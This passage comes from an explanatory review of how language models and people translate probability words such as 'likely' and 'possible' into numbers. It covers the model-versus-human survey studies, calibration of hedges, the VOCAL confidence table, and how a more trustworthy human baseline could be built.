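Belem and colleagues then replaced the uncheckable statements with 60 that were plainly true or false, such as claims about which city is the capital of Peru. The question was still about the speaker's belief. If Maria thinks it is "likely" that a city is the capital, the right answer depends on what she means by "likely", even if she is wrong about the city.

People managed this fairly well. Their average agreement score fell by 0.9, while the models' fell by 4.3. The six models that had agreed best with people gave the same phrase a number that averaged 7 points lower when the statement was false than when it was true. The difference varied greatly by phrase and was 49.5 points for "possible."

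The averaging formula for base rates helps interpret the size of these differences. A reader who knows a statement is true will treat its base rate as 100%, and one who knows it is false will treat it as 0%. If the phrase has weight w, their answers will differ by (1 − w) × 100 points. A difference of 7 points therefore means that the phrase has 93% of the weight and the model's own knowledge has 7%. For "possible", the two weights are about equal. People also rely most on what they already know when the phrase is neutral, like "possible", but the models relied on prior knowledge much more than the people who answered the same questions.

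The effect also appeared with 400 more statements taken from school science questions. Nine of the ten models gave significantly different answers for true and false ones, by 6 to 17 points. At a temperature of 1, which makes answers more random, the difference was about 11 points for GPT-4o, 12 for GPT-4 and 28 for ChatGPT.

Belem and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two passages, each saying that scientists believed something was "probable". ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that people are to blame for climate change, but only that a study "suggests" a "possible link" between vaccines and autism. A responsible human editor might well do the same, so the headlines are weaker evidence than the numbers. The numerical question was only about what the speaker believed, so the models' own knowledge should not have affected their answers.

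### Nineteen newer models

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several small open ones. Each model saw 11 phrases without a surrounding sentence and gave a number for each phrase ten times. The human baseline was the averages that Mosteller and Youtz compiled in 1990 from 20 studies.

The models' averages followed the human ones closely, and the phrases were in the same order. The match was nearly perfect for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but these were the easiest phrases to match because the instructions had already defined 0 as something that definitely won't happen, 50 as "a coin flip" and 100 as something that definitely will.

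The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and the human studies at about 37%. However, averages in the studies Mosteller and Youtz collected ranged from 27% to 55%, so the models' figure is within the human range. It may even match what many individuals said. If two thirds of people answer 50% and the rest answer 10%, the average is about 37%. A model that answers 50% then agrees with most people but is 13 points above the average.

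Petridis and colleagues also found that models gave higher numbers than people to both positive and negative phrases. One sign of this is the sum of the numbers for "likely" and "unlikely", which would be 100% if the two words were exact opposites. In people the sum is usually lower because, as Reagan and colleagues noticed in the 1980s, "unlikely" tends to be further from 50% than "likely". The models' sum was much closer to 100% than the sum from the pooled human studies, but the sum varies between human surveys.

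| Source | "Likely" plus "unlikely" |
|---|---|
| Mosteller and Youtz, averages of 20 studies | 85 |
| University of Illinois, medians of 123 people | 90 |
| Kucharski, averages of 5,174 people | 92 |
| Petridis and colleagues, averages of 19 models | 96 |
| 2019 study of intelligence statements, phrases alone | 97 |

The models look unusual when compared with the oldest data, but not when compared with the newer surveys. Petridis and colleagues acknowledge that people's interpretations may have changed since the norms were published. Differences in who took part or how researchers asked the question would have the same effect.

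The study also found weak signs that models inflate negative phrases more than positive ones. The extra inflation averaged about 2 points across the 19 models, with a median of 0.9, and was of borderline statistical significance. This is too small to support strong advice about which hedges a model should avoid, especially since the study tested only one wording of the question.

### One answer, several baselines

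Suppose a model puts "likely" at 80%, and a researcher counts it as matching people if its answer is within 5 points of the typical human answer. That margin is natural because most people answer in steps of 5 or 10. Whether the model matches depends on which human answers the researcher uses.

| Human baseline for "likely" | Typical answer | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kucharski's quiz, phrase alone | 75% | 5 points | Pass |
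| 2019 study, phrase alone | 75% | 5 points | Pass |
| 2019 study, phrase in intelligence statements | 73% | 7 points | Fail |
| University of Illinois survey | 70% | 10 points | Fail |
| Earlier survey with climate statements | 54% | 26 points | Fail |
| Chinese students, *kěnéng* | 50% | 30 points | Fail |

The model's answer is 80% in every row. The two results from the 2019 study come from mostly the same people, who saw the phrase once on its own and once in statements. The last row is the least reasonable comparison, because *kěnéng* is closer to "possible" than to "likely".

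Changing the scoring rule can also change whether a model's answer counts as matching people's. An answer of 80% for "likely" is outside the middle half of answers in the University of Illinois survey (65% to 75%) but inside the middle 80% of answers in Kucharski's quiz (60% to 85%). Official definitions differ too, since the IPCC's includes 80% but US rain forecasters use the word only for 60% and 70%.

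The choice of baseline can affect which of two models looks better. A second model that put "likely" at 70% would match the University of Illinois survey exactly, 10 points closer than the first model. The two would tie against Kucharski's quiz, with one 5 points too low and the other 5 points too high.

### Which gaps could the survey produce?

The models differ from people about as much as groups of people differ from each other, or as the same people's readings of a phrase differ from one sentence to another.

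| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 and 123 respondents, "likely" | 15 points |
| 19 models and 20 human studies, "possible" | 14 points |
| GPT-4 and people given the same task, average over 14 phrases | 5 points |
| People reading "likely" in intelligence and in climate statements | 19 points |
| Weather forecasters reading "chance" of a sprained ankle and of a dangerous reaction to a flu shot | 21 points |
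| Highest and lowest averages for "possible" in nine human studies | 28 points |
| Americans and Britons, same phrase | At most 2 points |

The effect of the answer format is harder to show in the table. Asking people for a range instead of a single number hardly changes the averages. But when people labelled possible costs of a road, most called a range "likely" when its probability was only 15%. None of the three model studies tried a labelling task like this, and the model gaps in the table all come from asking for a percentage.

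The survey could plausibly have produced most of the 15-point gap for "likely". Using Kucharski's quiz as the baseline removes 5 points, and sentences about common events could account for several more. The gap for "possible" is half the difference between the highest and lowest human studies, so the survey could have produced all of it. Nationality is a poor explanation for either gap when everyone answers in English, because Americans and Britons differ so little.

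The survey can't explain why models gave different numbers to the same phrase in true and false statements, because people answered the same questions and changed their answers much less. A mismatch of methods is also unlikely to explain why OLMo (7B) and Gemma (2B) failed to give higher numbers to stronger phrases, since eight other models managed it with similar prompts.

Models also give a narrower spread of answers than people do. A better-matched survey would probably not remove this difference, because Belem and colleagues found it using the same statements and phrases for models and people. Raising the temperature made most models' answers more varied, but not GPT-4's. A researcher who used a model in place of survey respondents would therefore see much more agreement about "possible" than exists among people.

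The human answers came from 94 people, whereas each model is more like one person answering many times. One person's answers would probably also vary less than a crowd's, so a narrow spread is not evidence that a model misunderstands a phrase. Belem and colleagues' participants judged every phrase twice, so their data could show how much a single person's answers vary, which would be a fairer standard for a single model.

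### Models have elicitation effects too

The form of the question changes models' answers as well as people's. In early tests, Petridis and colleagues found that some models used the scale backwards, giving higher numbers to less likely events. They therefore defined 0, 50 and 100 in the final instructions.

They also ran the whole test again, asking each model to explain its number in three or four sentences. With explanations, a model's ten answers were usually more consistent with one another, but the models differed more from each other. The extra inflation of negative phrases shrank in 13 of the 19 models. Some models' positions in a ranking on this measure would depend on whether the prompt asked for a reason.

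For "possible", the explanations had the opposite effect on several large models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. Each tended to repeat one default answer when it gave no explanation, but its answers varied much more when it gave one, even though the same models hardly varied on nearly every other phrase. Petridis and colleagues suggest that explaining the answer brought out several interpretations of the word. People also interpret it in more than one way, and their numbers form separate groups, but ten answers per model were too few to test whether the models' numbers do the same.

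Some of the strange answers had nothing to do with the phrase. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, sometimes gave "impossible" a probability of 50%, explaining that it had no other information, and once gave it 90%. gpt-oss-20b gave "almost certain" a probability of 1%, and its explanation was about how rarely anyone would type the text of the question. Averaging the answers would count this one as a very odd reading of "almost certain".

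### From number to word and back

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models convert between numbers and phrases consistently. They gave a model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase to describe it. In a separate query, they asked what number that phrase meant. A model that is given 83, answers "very likely" and then puts "very likely" at 90 has an error of 7 points. They did this 150 times with each model.

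| Model | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20.7 |
| Answering 50 every time | 25.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 |

Some error is unavoidable because a model has fewer phrases than there are numbers. If its answers take k different values, spaced evenly along the scale, each value covers a range 100/k points wide. Numbers in that range are on average a quarter of that width, or 25/k points, from the middle. GPT-5.5 used 15 different values, so it would have an error of about 1.7 points even if it were perfectly consistent. The other 2.8 points come from disagreement between its two answers.

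When given the same number five times, Gemma 4 8B chose about three different phrases on average, while GPT-5.4 nearly always chose the same one. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family.

Petridis and colleagues didn't give people the round-trip test, so it is unclear whether an error of 4 or 5 points is better or worse than human consistency. People also contradict themselves, as the repeated pairs in Kucharski's quiz showed. But the test does show that the small models' single answers are unreliable. If a model puts "likely" at 75% but then uses the word for a 40% chance, its agreement with a human median of 75% means very little.

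### Do models use hedges as they define them?

In the round trip, the researchers supply the probability, but when a model answers a real question, it has to estimate its own confidence and choose a hedge, such as "probably" or "I think", to match. A model could define "likely" just as people do and still use the word whether its confidence is 55% or 95%.

Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of 20 measurements and asked it to choose a phrase for the chance that the next one would fall below a certain value. GPT-4 did better than random guessing but was far from perfect. It often chose the same phrase even when the chance changed, so it scored nearly perfectly on a measure that accepted repeated answers.

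This test's scoring also depended on a scale. In one example, 12 of the 20 measurements, or 60%, were below 99. The scoring range for "likely" began just above 61%, so the correct answer was "maybe", and "likely" counted as a mistake. On the US intelligence scale, where "likely" starts at 55%, "likely" would have been correct and "maybe" would have been the mistake.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, studied the hedges models write when they answer questions. They gave each hedge a value from human surveys and checked whether more confident wording went with correct answers. It did in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. In the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, the human values predicted correctness worse than chance. So the human meaning of a model's hedge gives some indication of whether its answer is correct, but not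 a reliable one.

This result leaves open whether the models use words differently from people or misjudge how much they know, as with radiologists who write "likely pneumonia". In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tried to avoid this problem by comparing hedges with the model's own confidence instead of with the facts. They had a model answer the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the original. If 5 out of 20 did, the confidence was 75%. They then averaged the confidence of all the sentences that contained "I think" to find the confidence that this hedge stood for.

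The researchers applied the method to 13 models and 11 sets of questions. The confidence each hedge stood for was fairly steady within a set but shifted between sets. For GPT-5, a hedge's average confidence on one set differed from the confidence of individual sentences by 11 points on similar questions and by 26 points on other sets. Yet GPT-5 was one of the best models in the round trip, with an error of under 5 points. It can match words with numbers consistently when given the number, but its own hedges stand for different levels of confidence on different subjects.

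Liu and Cohan also found that different hedges often stood for similar levels of confidence. This is partly expected, because a model normally gives its best answer, which would seldom warrant the word "unlikely". More troubling, the ranking of the hedges looked quite stable across tasks only when the researchers included sentences without any hedge, which gave the ranking a fixed point. Without those sentences, the average correlation between the rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) had likewise reported that models have difficulty keeping hedges in a consistent order.

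Under this method, a model that has learned a common mistake will repeat it in every answer and appear fully confident, even if it would put its chance of being right much lower when asked. But *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that confidence inferred from a model's wording matched its accuracy better than the percentages the model stated. If so, the number a model gives for "likely" in a survey may be a worse guide to its answers than the way it uses the word.

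## What happens when survey answers become the standard for training or scoring a model?

Some researchers train models on survey answers, or use the answers to decide how confident a model's wording sounds. An error in the survey then ends up in the model or in its score.

### How an error reaches the model

We can write the average that a survey records for a phrase as a sum:

recorded average = meaning in use + method effect + sample effect + noise

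The method effect is whatever the question, the answer format and the surrounding sentence add to an answer. The sample effect comes from asking people who differ from those the researcher wants to study. Noise is chance differences between respondents, including slips and rounding.

Suppose people on average use "likely" to mean a 65% chance, but the survey method raises the average answer by 5 points and the sample raises it by another 3. Suppose also that individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points. The average of n answers then has a fixed error of 8 points and a random error of about 20/√n. The typical total error is the square root of the sum of the two errors' squares.

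| Respondents | Random error | Fixed error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.0 | 8 | 8.9 |
| 400 | 1.0 | 8 | 8.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 8 | 8.0 |

More respondents make the wrong figure, 73%, look more precise but don't correct it. A model trained on these answers learns to output 73%, even if it started at the correct 65%. If the survey is used only for scoring, a model that outputs 73% gets a perfect score and one that outputs 65% loses 8 points, so a company that chooses between them by score will pick the less accurate model.

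The sum is a simplification, because meaning in use is an average over many speakers, and the same method can raise the answers for one phrase and lower them for another.

### An average that nobody gave

Some of the 20-point spread isn't noise, because people really do mean different things by a word. Averaging removes those differences too. Suppose half of the respondents put "possible" at 10% and the other half at 50%. A common training method penalizes a model by the squared distance between its answer and each person's. The average penalty for an answer a is

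(a − 30)² + 400,

where 30 is the mean of the human answers and 400 is their variance. The best answer is therefore 30%, which nobody gave. If the penalty is the plain distance instead, every answer from 10% to 50% does equally well. A rule that counts only exact matches favours 10% or 50%. So the choice of penalty alone can decide what a model learns to mean by "possible".

Training towards the whole spread of answers avoids this problem. Many earlier studies of opinion surveys had treated a group's majority answer as the view of the whole group. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, tried something closer to using the whole spread. They had fifteen models estimate what share of people would choose each answer to questions such as how much they trust doctors, then fitted a regression that moved the models' percentages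 closer to the real ones. On questions that weren't used to fit the regression, agreement with the human answers rose by an average of about 16 points on a 100-point scale, though it fell for some groups.

Using the full distribution of answers as the target preserves disagreement, but it also preserves any bias the survey question introduced. If the question raised everyone's answer by 5 points, the whole distribution is 5 points too high.

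### One table from several kinds of survey

VOCAL, which Duan and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, uses phrase surveys to estimate a model's confidence from its hedges. It starts from a table that gives each of 115 phrases a value between 0 and 1, based on an average of 336 human ratings per phrase. Software can then flag doubtful answers without asking the model the same question many times.

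The ratings come from studies published between 1967 and 2022 that measured different things. Some reported the average percentage people gave. For a 1982 study that reported ranges, Duan and colleagues took the midpoint of the interquartile range, so "likely", at 55% to 85%, became 0.70. They rescaled ratings from a 2009 study, which used a scale from 1 to 7, to run from 0 to 1. A rating of 6 became (6 − 1)/6, or 0.83, although someone who rates a phrase 6 out of 7 hasn't given a probability of 83%. The fourth main source was Vogel and colleagues' meta-analysis. Duan and colleagues then averaged the values, weighting them partly by "study prominence".

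Some of the resulting values are odd. "Absolutely certain" is at 0.92, the same as "almost certain" and below "certain" at 0.96. Adding "quite" raises "likely" from 0.66 to 0.72 but lowers "probable" from 0.68 to 0.60. These phrases have very different numbers of ratings, so their values come from different mixes of studies. The reversals are probably due to differences in method and sample rather than to what the words mean in English. More than twenty of the phrases rest on the answers of only 27 people, while "possible" has 2,663 ratings.

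### How well the human values worked

Duan and colleagues scored the table's predictions with AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has more confident wording than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Ties count as half, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The human values beat guessing in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. For GPT-4o on a set of science exam questions, they also beat two standard methods by about 5 points out of 100. One uses the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, and the other compares several answers to the same question. On most question sets, however, stronger methods of this kind did better than the human values.

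This score depends only on the order of the values, so an error shared by all phrases, such as every value being 8 points too high, doesn't change it. Errors that differ between phrases can change the order, and a table that mixes several methods is especially prone to such errors.

The one failure was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where it scored 0.41. Some of that could be chance. If the model got 95% of 1,000 questions right, there would be only 50 wrong answers to rank, and the score could easily move by 0.04 in either direction. But a score this low suggests that the model tended to word its mistakes slightly more confidently than its correct answers.

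### Fitting the values to each model

VOCAL's second step replaces the human values with ones learned from a model's own record. The researchers collect answers that contain hedges, mark each as right or wrong, and look for the values that best predict the marks. For an answer with confidence c, the penalty is

−z log(c) − (1 − z) log(1 − c),

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer with several hedges gets the average of their values. For a phrase that always appears alone, the best value is simply the share of its answers that were right. If a model writes "likely" in 40 answers and 30 are right, "likely" gets 0.75.

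Fitting improved the score across models and question sets. For GPT-4o on the mathematics problems, the score rose from 0.41 to about 0.6. But reversing the human table, so that confident phrases count as doubtful ones, would have given 0.59 without any fitting.

The fitted values themselves are hard to take seriously as meanings.

| Phrase | Human table | GPT-4o, science | GPT-3.5, science | GPT-3.5, medicine |
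|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.88 | Not given |
| "Likely" | 0.66 | 0.00 | Not given | 1.00 |
| "I think" | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| "Not completely confident" | Not given | Not given | 0.76 | 0.00 |

For GPT-3.5 on medical questions, "likely" has a value of 0.997 and "highly likely" has a value of 0.008. Duan and colleagues take such gaps as evidence that models and people attach different levels of confidence to the same words. A simpler explanation is that some of the phrases were rare. If a phrase appeared in only two answers and both were wrong, its best value would be 0. All the values published for GPT-4o are multiples of 1/31, which also suggests that they come from a small number of cases or runs. The tables include words that aren't hedges, such as "because" at 0.36 and "important" at 0.00, so the values partly reflect which questions a word happened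 to appear in.

VOCAL makes the values of rare phrases more stable by pulling the values of similar phrases slightly towards each other. It measures similarity by how many three-part sequences two phrases share. If the parts are letters, "likely" and "unlikely" share two-thirds of their sequences, while "likely" and "probable" share none.

The learned values still contain some real information, since values fitted to one model's science answers predicted other models' errors with scores between 0.60 and 0.72. More data helped considerably. In one test, the score rose from about 0.52 with 100 training answers to 0.60 with 500.

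### What a hedge tells a reader

A fitted value measures how often a model's answers are right when they use a phrase, not what the phrase conveys to a reader. If a model writes "likely" in 100 answers and 40 are right, software with a fitted table will correctly treat each of those answers as having a 40% chance of being right. But a person who takes "likely" to mean 70% will still trust them far too much, because fitting doesn't change the wording the person sees.

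The software can use the human survey as a starting guess and replace it with better data, but the survey measures the right thing for the person, because what matters there is what readers will believe. The 30-point difference between the two numbers is how far the model's wording misleads people. Calling the fitted value the model's "meaning" hides that difference.

The track record is also harder to interpret because the researchers told each model to include uncertainty phrases in its answers and supplied a list of them. In one example, DeepSeek-V3.1 correctly said that looking into sunlight can trigger a sneeze, but added that it was "not completely confident". Without the instruction, it gave the same answer five times and expressed little or no doubt. In another example, it said it was "fairly confident" about a "most likely" diagnosis, wording that averages 0.81 in the human table,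 but the diagnosis was wrong.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, warn that a model's stated confidence may reflect a learned style of communication. Some methods use a second model to assign a number to each hedge based on the sentence it appears in, instead of taking the number from a fixed table. This accounts for context, but the number then depends on how the second model interprets hedges.

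### Training on 123 people's answers

Researchers used phrase surveys as training data for some years before VOCAL. Sileo and Moens (2022), in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, gave each phrase its median answer from Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey, which later served as the human baseline for GPT-4. They combined these medians with an existing collection of sentence pairs for which people had estimated the probability of the second sentence given the first.

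For example, given that a man in a white shirt is taking a picture, the model had to choose between "It is certain that a man takes a picture" and the same sentence with a wrong phrase, such as "It is unlikely". The right phrase was the one whose median survey answer was closest to the estimated probability, and the wrong one was always at least 40 points away from it.

The two small models tested, both now long outdated, chose correctly about half the time, the rate expected from guessing. After training on these examples, one reached 84%, close to the 90% that two language researchers scored on a sample of the questions.

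The 40-point gap protects this test from most errors in the survey. Moving "likely" from 70% to 75% might change which phrase counts as the closest match, but "unlikely" would still be wrong. Sileo and Moens also built a second test in which models had to combine several statements, such as one event that is likely and another that is impossible. To check how much errors would matter, they randomly shifted the starting probabilities by 20%, and the final probability moved by less than 40 points in 98% of cases.

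So a rough baseline can be good enough for teaching or testing rough distinctions, but that roughness also limits what the test can show. A model could do very well without separating "likely" from "highly likely". The method also treats two phrases with the same median as interchangeable, even if one draws attention to an event happening and the other to its not happening.

### Half of people ask for "truthfulness"

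Companies also train models to be truthful, helpful or harmless, and often rely on people's judgements to decide which answers qualify. "Truthful" can't be defined as a percentage, but researchers still have to turn those judgements into data.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses a survey called PRISM, in which 1,500 English-speaking online workers wrote a few sentences about how an AI model should behave. One researcher sorted the answers into categories of values. The most common was truthfulness, which 729 people (49%) asked for.

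Their requests varied. Most just used words such as "factual" or "accurate". Among those who said more, some wanted all sides of an issue so they could make up their own minds. Others wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts, and a smaller group mentioned scientific methods such as peer review. Some wanted the truth even when it is unpopular and objected to "political correctness". A model that always deferred to expert consensus would satisfy one of these groups and annoy another.

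The study shows less clearly how deeply people disagree. Someone who asks for sources and someone who asks for several viewpoints may have mentioned different parts of the same idea. The answers averaged only 40 words, and the people who just wrote "factual" may hold any of these views. The 49% figure also depends on the categories, since "honest" was counted separately, with 9%. When a second person independently sorted a tenth of the answers, the two sorters agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

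The same people had also rated how important it was for a model to produce "factual and informative responses". *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports an average rating of 88.7 out of 100. This suggests that most people do care about truth, but many didn't think to mention it in the open question, perhaps because they took it for granted. Anyone who saw only the answers to that question might conclude that half the public doesn't care about truth.

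### What people ask for and what they reward

PRISM's participants then talked to AI models and rated the models' responses, so researchers can compare what people said they wanted with what they preferred. Chen and colleagues studied 29,347 of these ratings. Because participants saw up to four models' responses to the same prompt, researchers can look for features that went with higher ratings.

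Length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey never asked about it. Responses that were one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale. Responses that stuck closely to the prompt also scored well, while those with language typical of refusals and disclaimers scored about 2 points lower. Participants also tended to see longer responses as more factual. They may be partly right, since a longer response can contain more facts, but nobody in this analysis checked whether those facts were true.

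Chen and colleagues found that the link between people's stated priorities and their ratings depended on how each quality was measured. One measure of factuality counted numbers and capitalized words in a response. On measures like this, people who called a quality important didn't reward it noticeably more than others did. When the researchers instead used other participants' opinions of each model, people who called a quality important did favour the models that others considered strong on it. With only the first kind of measure, the researchers would have concluded that people don't know what they want, even though the weak link was largely due to the measure.

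Training on such ratings would push a model towards longer answers whether or not they are more accurate. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* gives a small example of the problem. In a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations, it found 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. Twice, a participant chose the response with the most errors. These participants may well have wanted the truth, but the ratings recorded only which response they preferred.

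### The layout of the screen

The design of a labelling task can change the labels, even when similar people label the same material using the same definitions. In 2023, Christoph Kern, Stephanie Eckman, Jacob Beck and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning people to five versions of a task in which they labelled tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. One version asked about both categories on a single screen, while others put them on separate screens or changed which came first. The share of tweets labelled as hateful or offensive differed between versions, and so did the predictions of models trained on those labels.

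Because people were assigned at random, differences between the groups can't explain the result beyond chance. The screen layout produced a method effect in the labels, and the model learned it from them. A team that uses only one layout can't detect this effect, because all of its labels carry it and the trained model's output will match them.

Layout can also distort the scoring of models. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner gave 43 models questions from a large US government survey. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, often favoured whichever answer was labelled A. When the researchers shuffled the answers to cancel this out, most models chose each answer almost equally often, as if at random.

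A model that spreads its answers evenly across the options can appear to agree with a particular group. Suppose one group of people splits 55 to 45 on a yes-or-no question and another splits 90 to 10. A model that picks at random will split about 50 to 50 and appear to share the first group's views. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this effect explained much of the apparent similarity between models and particular social groups in earlier research. For probability phrases, the risk of this error is smaller when a model types a number, because there are no lettered options to favour.

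### Does alignment training narrow a model's concepts?

If training towards an average erases disagreement, models should become more uniform after alignment training, in which developers use preferences between responses to make a model more helpful and safe. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) tested this in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* with five pairs of small open models, each pair having one model with alignment training and one without. They simulated groups of people by giving a model different personal descriptions or by making its output more random.

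One task was to give the colour that goes best with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". The other was the animal and politician comparison that Marti and colleagues had used to count variants of a concept. Among people, the estimated probability that a word had more than one variant was 43% for animals and 69% for politicians. A few of the models without alignment reached the human level on this task, but most were well below it.

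The aligned models were generally less diverse, except in one pair based on Google's Gemma, but the effect was modest. Alignment lowered the probability of multiple concepts by about 8 percentage points. In the colour task, it lowered the diversity score by only 0.5. The human score was 15.8, so most of the gap between models and people must have other causes.

The study also provides little evidence about human feedback. Four of the five aligned models learned from preferences generated by other AI systems. The fifth, Llama-Chat, learned from people, but its unaligned partner gave so many invalid answers that Murthy and colleagues left it out. The results are reasonable evidence that alignment can narrow small models' answers, but they don't show that averaging human disagreement is the reason, or whether much larger models behave the same way.

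### Is a reader's survey the right standard after all?

People mostly encounter a model's words as readers. If they take "likely" to mean 70%, a model should use it for probabilities of about 70% so that they understand it correctly, even if other writers use it differently. On this view, the first term in the sum above should be what readers understand, and a survey that asks people what a phrase conveys is designed to measure the right thing. Any mismatch between how people define a word and how they use it in writing matters much less.

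This is a good argument for using comprehension surveys, but it doesn't justify using most of the existing ones, because they ask about phrases on their own, while users read them in answers about a particular illness or investment. The weather forecasters gave "a chance" a much higher number for a sprained ankle than for a dangerous reaction to a flu shot. Both numbers reflect how they understood the phrase, so a single number for "a chance" will be wrong in at least one of those contexts. Readers also differ, so a single target will suit some of a model's users better than others.

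Defenders can also say that survey errors of 5 or 10 points hardly matter if models are overconfident by much more than that, but whether they are depends on the phrase. Suppose a model is right 68% of the time when it writes "almost certain", which is roughly GPT-4o's fitted value on the science questions. In Kucharski's quiz, the middle 80% of answers for that phrase ran from 90% to 99%. The model is overconfident by more than 20 points against any standard in that range, and no plausible survey error would change the conclusion.

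Suppose the model is right 65% of the time when it writes "likely". It is overconfident by 10 points measured against the quiz's median of 75%, but underconfident by 11 measured against the 54% that people gave for "likely" in climate statements. A developer who trusts the quiz figure will train the model to use the word more sparingly, while one who trusts the climate figure will train it to use the word more freely. Earlier studies disagree even more widely about "possible".

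Readers' ability to adapt also gives the defence some support. After 20 short examples, listeners in the gumball experiments had learned how a particular speaker used "probably". People who talk to the same model every day might learn its habits too, and then a standard that was 5 points off would do little harm. But they could learn only if the model used its hedges consistently. GPT-5's hedges stood for different levels of confidence on different subjects, so what a user learned from its answers about history might be wrong for medicine.

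## How could a more trustworthy human baseline be built?

A researcher who distrusts the existing surveys could run a better one, promote official definitions, or print a number beside each phrase. Only a better survey measures what people already mean. Definitions and printed numbers are meant to change what readers understand, and researchers have tested both on thousands of people.

### A better survey

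The easiest improvement is to give people and models the same sentences, question and answer format, as Belem and colleagues did. Each person could also do several tasks, such as typing a number, giving a range and choosing an outcome, which would show whether that person's answers differ between tasks. If researchers published every answer instead of a median, others could apply their own scoring rules. The respondents should resemble the people who will use the model, which for a global chatbot means including many more people from countries like India.

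Many studies leave out basic information about their respondents. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) checked three years of language technology papers against 20 reporting criteria and found that they often omitted details such as how the researchers recruited people, how well those people agreed and what instructions they received. Any mention counted as reporting, so the real gaps are probably wider. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people formed a human baseline, how they recruited them, and how the people's test differed from the model's. Under such a rule, the GPT-4 study would have had to report the question its 123 human respondents answered.

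The main drawback of a better survey is its length. Ho and colleagues had Canadian intelligence analysts rate how well each of 11 probabilities fitted each of eight phrases, which took 88 ratings. Testing 12 phrases in four sentences each, and asking everything twice, would take 1,056. A common shortcut is to ask only for the lowest, best and highest probability for each phrase and join the three points with straight lines, which would reduce the total to 288 answers.

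The shortcut can produce inconsistent answers. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, asked 1,202 Canadians and Americans for these three figures, and about 19% gave a best estimate outside their own range. Mandel and Irwin kept these answers unchanged, Wintle and colleagues put the figures in order, and Ho and colleagues discarded them. Each choice would produce a slightly different baseline from the same survey.

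Asking for a range also doesn't identify everyone who answers 50 because they have no better number. Mandel and Irwin's participants read a forecast that it was "likely" or "unlikely" that half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive, or would die. When the forecast contained only the word, 37% of people put their best estimate within a point of 50. A quarter of this group gave the same number for the lowest and highest probability, rather than the wide range that might be expected from people with no idea. Hardly anyone gave the same number for both when the forecast included numbers.

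Mandel and Irwin suspect that about a tenth of people can't turn such words into numbers. The word "half" in the forecast may also have suggested 50 to some of them. A survey could at least let people say that a phrase brings no number to mind, which would keep their 50s out of the average.

### How well do people agree with themselves?

People's inconsistency limits how closely any model can match their answers. Suppose each answer is a person's settled value plus a random error that changes every time. If people answer twice, the correlation between the two sets of answers, r, is the share of the variation that comes from real differences between people. A model that predicted everyone's settled value exactly would correlate with their answers at only √r, because it couldn't predict the errors. If the model's answers also vary, and correlate at m when it is run twice, the highest possible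 correlation falls to √(r × m).

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tests how well models can stand in for survey respondents, uses 0.78 as the typical human repeat correlation for questionnaires. At that level, a perfect model would score 0.88, or 0.84 if the model's own repeat correlation were 0.90. A researcher who assumed that the maximum was 1 would wrongly conclude from a score of 0.84 that the model could still improve a lot.

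The same limit applies when error is measured in percentage points. If one person's answers for "likely" have a standard deviation of 5 points, two of those answers will differ by 5.6 points on average, and a model that always gives the person's average answer will still miss by an average of 4 points. A model can come much closer to a group average, because these errors largely cancel out across people.

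The two surveys should be far enough apart that people forget their answers, but close enough that their views don't change. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compares simulated respondents with people who retook one survey after ten days or another after two years. Some of those people had really changed their opinions, so the figures understate how reliably they answered. What people mean by "likely" probably changes more slowly, but someone who repeats the task after ten minutes may remember typing 70. Repeating it after a week, with the items in a new order, would be a reasonable compromise. The simulated respondents also answered reworded questions, which is a useful check because a model may be consistent only when the prompt is identical.

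Evidence on whether people use probability phrases consistently is mixed. The students who drew membership functions twice produced similar curves each time. But Wallsten and Budescu describe an experiment in which 20 people repeatedly put the chances shown on spinners into words and came up with 111 different phrases for 11 probabilities. In about half of cases, the probabilities a phrase was used for varied more within one person than between people. Jaffe-Katz, Budescu and Wallsten (1989) report that people were more consistent when they judged the same events in numbers.

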